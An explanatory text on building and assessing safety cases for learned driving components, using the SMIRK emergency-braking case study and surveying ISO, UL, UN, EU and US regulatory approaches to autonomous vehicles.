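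Developers can use past incidents to check a simulator. For example, before Waymo uses a simulator to show that it has fixed illegal school bus passes, it could run the faulty software from August 2025 in reconstructions of the real incidents. If that software waited correctly for the simulated buses, the repaired software's success in the same simulator would be very weak evidence that the repair works.

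## Presenting the evidence to an assessor or regulator

A safety case explains why evidence such as test results, heatmaps and proofs supports the claim that a system is safe, so that the assessor does not have to work this out alone. It consists of claims about the system, evidence, and an argument connecting them. The argument usually splits a broad claim into narrower ones, until a test, proof or inspection can support each one.

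For the invented stripe detector, one narrow claim might be that the repaired model's detection rate falls by no more than six percentage points when the stripes are missing. The evidence is the paired test on 200 photographs. The argument is that the photographs represent the roads in the operational design domain, that the editing did not affect the result, and that the developer tested the version installed in the cars. If any of these assumptions is false, the evidence does not support the claim, even if the test result is correct.

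### The safety case for SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million weights checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then checks any detection, mainly with an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the image and reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data, so the cage rejects the detection. If the cage accepts the detection, the car brakes as hard as it can.

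Borg and colleagues deliberately limited the operational design domain to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case still needed 34 separate items of documentation, data and results. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that builds the argument in six stages. They argue in turn that they chose the right part of the system to examine, that the requirements address the hazards, that the data are sufficient, that they trained the model appropriately, that independent tests confirm the model meets the requirements, and that it still meets them inside the whole system.

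The two hazards they identified are missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking", when the car brakes for something that isn't a pedestrian. Both can kill, and a driver has almost no chance to counteract ghost braking.

The simulator produced 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians (eight figures, each making the same 616 movements) and 100 with simple shapes such as cones. Borg and colleagues used different figures for development and for each round of testing, so the network could not score well by memorising particular people. They trained it on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. Engineers who had not helped build the network then tested it on about 209,000 images of a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker and two shapes.

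| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, so the case depends on the cage. Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete component meets every requirement, but the last row contradicts this. Their specification allows 1% of sequences to contain more than one miss, but they compare the results with a limit of 3%. An assessor who read only the results would not notice the change.

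### The construction worker

The cage reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. The published counts for each figure, which cover all distances, show which additional pedestrians were missed.

| Figure | Missed by detector alone | Missed with safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
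| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, where the requirements don't apply. But all the misses the cage added were within 50 metres, and 92% of them were of the construction worker. Since the figures made the same movements, each should appear in about 29,000 images at that range. The cage and detector together therefore missed the worker in about 9% of nearby images, above the 7% limit for pedestrians as a whole.

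SMIRK's operational design domain includes road workers, and the component is also required to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues closely examined one group, children, whom they considered the most difficult, but they do not discuss the worker.

The fault probably arose because the autoencoder's training data included no work clothes. Repeating the test with only the clothes changed would confirm or refute this. The fault could matter more in operation than the 9% suggests, because once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting that object in later images.

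### Braking on time and still hitting someone

Borg and colleagues also tested the complete system in 25 pedestrian scenarios. They chose these from 2,430 combinations of position, speed, angle and appearance so that every pair of values occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, including the four with the construction worker, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them.

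In one collision, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second. Such a small drop is hard to reconcile with immediate full braking. On a dry road, a car can typically slow by about 8 metres per second every second. Even if the brakes had taken half a second to work, the car should have slowed to about 11 metres per second. The safety case contains no explanation for the difference.

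Neither collision violated a requirement, because the requirement was to brake when a collision was imminent, not to avoid one. Like Uber's braking delay in Tempe, the collisions show that a system can pass verification and still need validation. SMIRK also passed all 13 scenarios with shapes, and passed again when the scenarios were repeated with speeds and distances changed by up to 10%.

### What the argument assumes

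Some of SMIRK's assumptions are explicit, for example that the hazard analysis is correct and that the driver will take control if the cage rejects a pedestrian. Others come from the simulator, where every pedestrian has the same radar signature, nobody sits or lies on the road, and the background contains only what a programmer puts there. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this last restriction limits what the model can learn about objects other than pedestrians. They had to add cylinders to the training images before it could distinguish people from simple shapes.

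SMIRK's models produce no explanations of their outputs, and none of the 34 items is an analysis of what individual detections depended on. Such an analysis would be useful because the detector may respond partly to any upright object on an otherwise empty road. Without the cage, it often mistook cones and pyramids for people.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for electronics and software in cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a programming error. It does not require explanations of a learned model's decisions. A detector that misses construction workers may not be malfunctioning in this sense, because the software runs as its developers built it.

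ISO 21448 fills this gap by covering hazards that arise when a system works as intended but its intended function is inadequate, including hazards caused by learned components. Developers identify conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, test the system under them, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptably small. According to Borg and colleagues, the standard sets high-level requirements and leaves each organisation to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is enough. Explanations can therefore help developers search for unknown conditions, but the standard does not prescribe them.

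ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and calls for an assurance argument, much like a safety case. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also centres on a safety case and does not prescribe a particular technology. This approach allows heatmaps and cluster analyses as evidence without making them compulsory. A developer who claims that either standard requires them should cite the clause.

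### The UN rules

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved its first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before sale, including Japan, South Korea and EU members. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group of countries, including the United States and China, where each government decides whether to adopt it.

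Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

Both versions require a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which describes the drafts shortly before their approval. The manufacturer must present a safety case, have a safety management system, and report serious events after the cars are on the road. An authority or assessor reviews the case and audits the choice of test scenarios. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information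 on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

Driving as well as a competent and careful driver is a stricter standard than driving as well as the average driver. Five human drivers passed the school bus in Austin that a Waymo car also passed, but a careful driver would have waited. The standard is also vague. A proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to determine what a competent and careful driver would do, if they explain their method. It would not favour any method. Two companies could then meet the same rule with quite different levels of safety, so an assessor has to examine the chosen benchmark as carefully as the results.

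Authorities may not be ready to do this for learned models. According to an earlier UN proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, they "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI features that perform safety-critical functions. Work on this continues. In papers from October 2026 listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour or to find the cause of an accident. Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them.

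The Netherlands proposed regulating AI mainly through a company's processes for handling data, testing models and controlling changes. Authorities would then not have to repeat their approval for every model update. This would avoid much repeated work, but it would make the company responsible for noticing when an update has side effects. That can be difficult, as it was with the software release that led to Waymo's school bus recall.

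### The European Union

The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The current consolidated version dates from March 2026.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to vehicles mostly indirectly. Article 2(2) exempts AI systems in products covered by EU vehicle-approval law from most of the Act's obligations. Article 109 instead requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes vehicle rules about AI safety components. Those requirements include suitable training data, record-keeping, human oversight, and enough transparency for the people who deploy a system to interpret its output. They do not specifically require heatmaps or clusters. A carmaker would have to meet them only to the extent that the vehicle rules include them.

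### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. According to Inside Global Tech, no federal safety rule specifically covered automated driving systems as of May 2026. A company can therefore certify a driverless car without submitting a safety case for its driving model to the federal government. States can add conditions, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

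Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla began offering rides in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next day, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). The agency is examining the process and technical data that Tesla used to certify up to 1,000 of the cars. Tesla did not request an exemption from the standards relevant to the missing controls, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026). Zoox, an Amazon company whose robotaxi also has no steering wheel, requested an exemption and received approval in July for a limited commercial service.

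This investigation covers vehicle safety standards, not the driving model, so NHTSA's finding on whether the Cybercab complies will not show how well it drives, including whether it brakes for pedestrians. The agency is also proposing to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars that only a computer can drive, which could settle part of the dispute without any new evidence about the driving.

Federal guidance may eventually address the model more directly. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA began collecting comments in July 2026 on an update to its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and testing methods. The comment period runs until July 2027. In an earlier *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA asked for views on the draft global regulation and how it might relate to future American rules.

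### Matching claims to evidence

In all three systems, an assessor has to decide whether each piece of evidence supports the claim it accompanies. Developers often offer weaker evidence that looks similar to what the claim requires.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Weaker evidence often offered |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the hazards | Hazard analysis, incident records and independent review | Passing every existing requirement |
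| The model works for every important group | Enough independent test images from each group | A high average |
| The model does not rely on a named shortcut | An intervention that rules out more than a stated loss | A heatmap that looks sensible |
| No other common shortcut exists | A documented search that also finds planted shortcuts | An audit that found nothing |
| The output stays within limits for a set of inputs | A formal proof | Tests at a few points in the set |
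| Failures are rarer than a stated rate | Counts from representative driving or a validated simulator | Examples of successful driving |
| The evidence applies to the current software | Repeated tests, or evidence that the change could not affect the result | Miles driven on older versions |

The second row would have exposed SMIRK's problem with the construction worker. The claim that no other common shortcut exists is the hardest to support. A developer can support it only if someone else can follow how the search was done.

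### Recording a manual cluster analysis

The following list is a proposal and does not come from any of the standards or regulations above. The entries on the right are invented examples for an audit of a pedestrian detector.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version and data sampled | Release 4.2; 10,000 pedestrian images from 6,000 clips, picked at random and not used in training |
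| Explanation method and its checks | LRP with γ = 0.25; deletion tests with two kinds of filling |
| Every layer and setting tried | Three layers, two numbers of eigenvectors, t-SNE and UMAP: 12 maps |
| Clusters examined | 31, with the images in each and its boundary on the map |
| Clusters dismissed, and why | 22: 14 showed valid features, and 8 were frames from a single drive |
| Who judged them, and what they knew | A road safety engineer and a machine learning engineer, working separately and without suggested names |
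| Agreement between judges | The same verdict on 27 of 31 clusters |
| Interventions run, including those with no effect | One for each of the nine suspicious clusters, with the number of image pairs and the change in detection rate |
| Planted shortcuts found | Seven of ten, with how common and how visible each one was |

The record should include unsuccessful maps because an auditor who tries a hundred settings and reports only the clearest map makes the result look more certain than it is. It should also include the dismissed clusters so that a second inspector can review them. A cluster dismissed as frames from a single drive might reflect a shortcut that happened to occur only on that drive.

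Simple agreement can make the judges look more consistent than they are. In the example, they agreed on 87% of the clusters, but most clusters were harmless and they would often have agreed by chance. Suppose each judge flagged seven clusters as suspicious, five of which were the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 27/31 or 0.87, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, $(7/31)^2 + (24/31)^2$, or 0.65. This gives a kappa of 0.63, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The judges agreed on only five of the nine clusters that at least one of them had flagged. The auditor should run an intervention on all nine instead of settling the four disagreements by vote.

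Companies may resist naming the people who made these judgments. SMIRK's industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project removed most of the details of who contributed what. A company could give the assessor the names in confidence and publish only each person's qualifications and role. The assessor could then question the person who dismissed a cluster, and ask someone else to judge the same images without seeing the first person's judgment.
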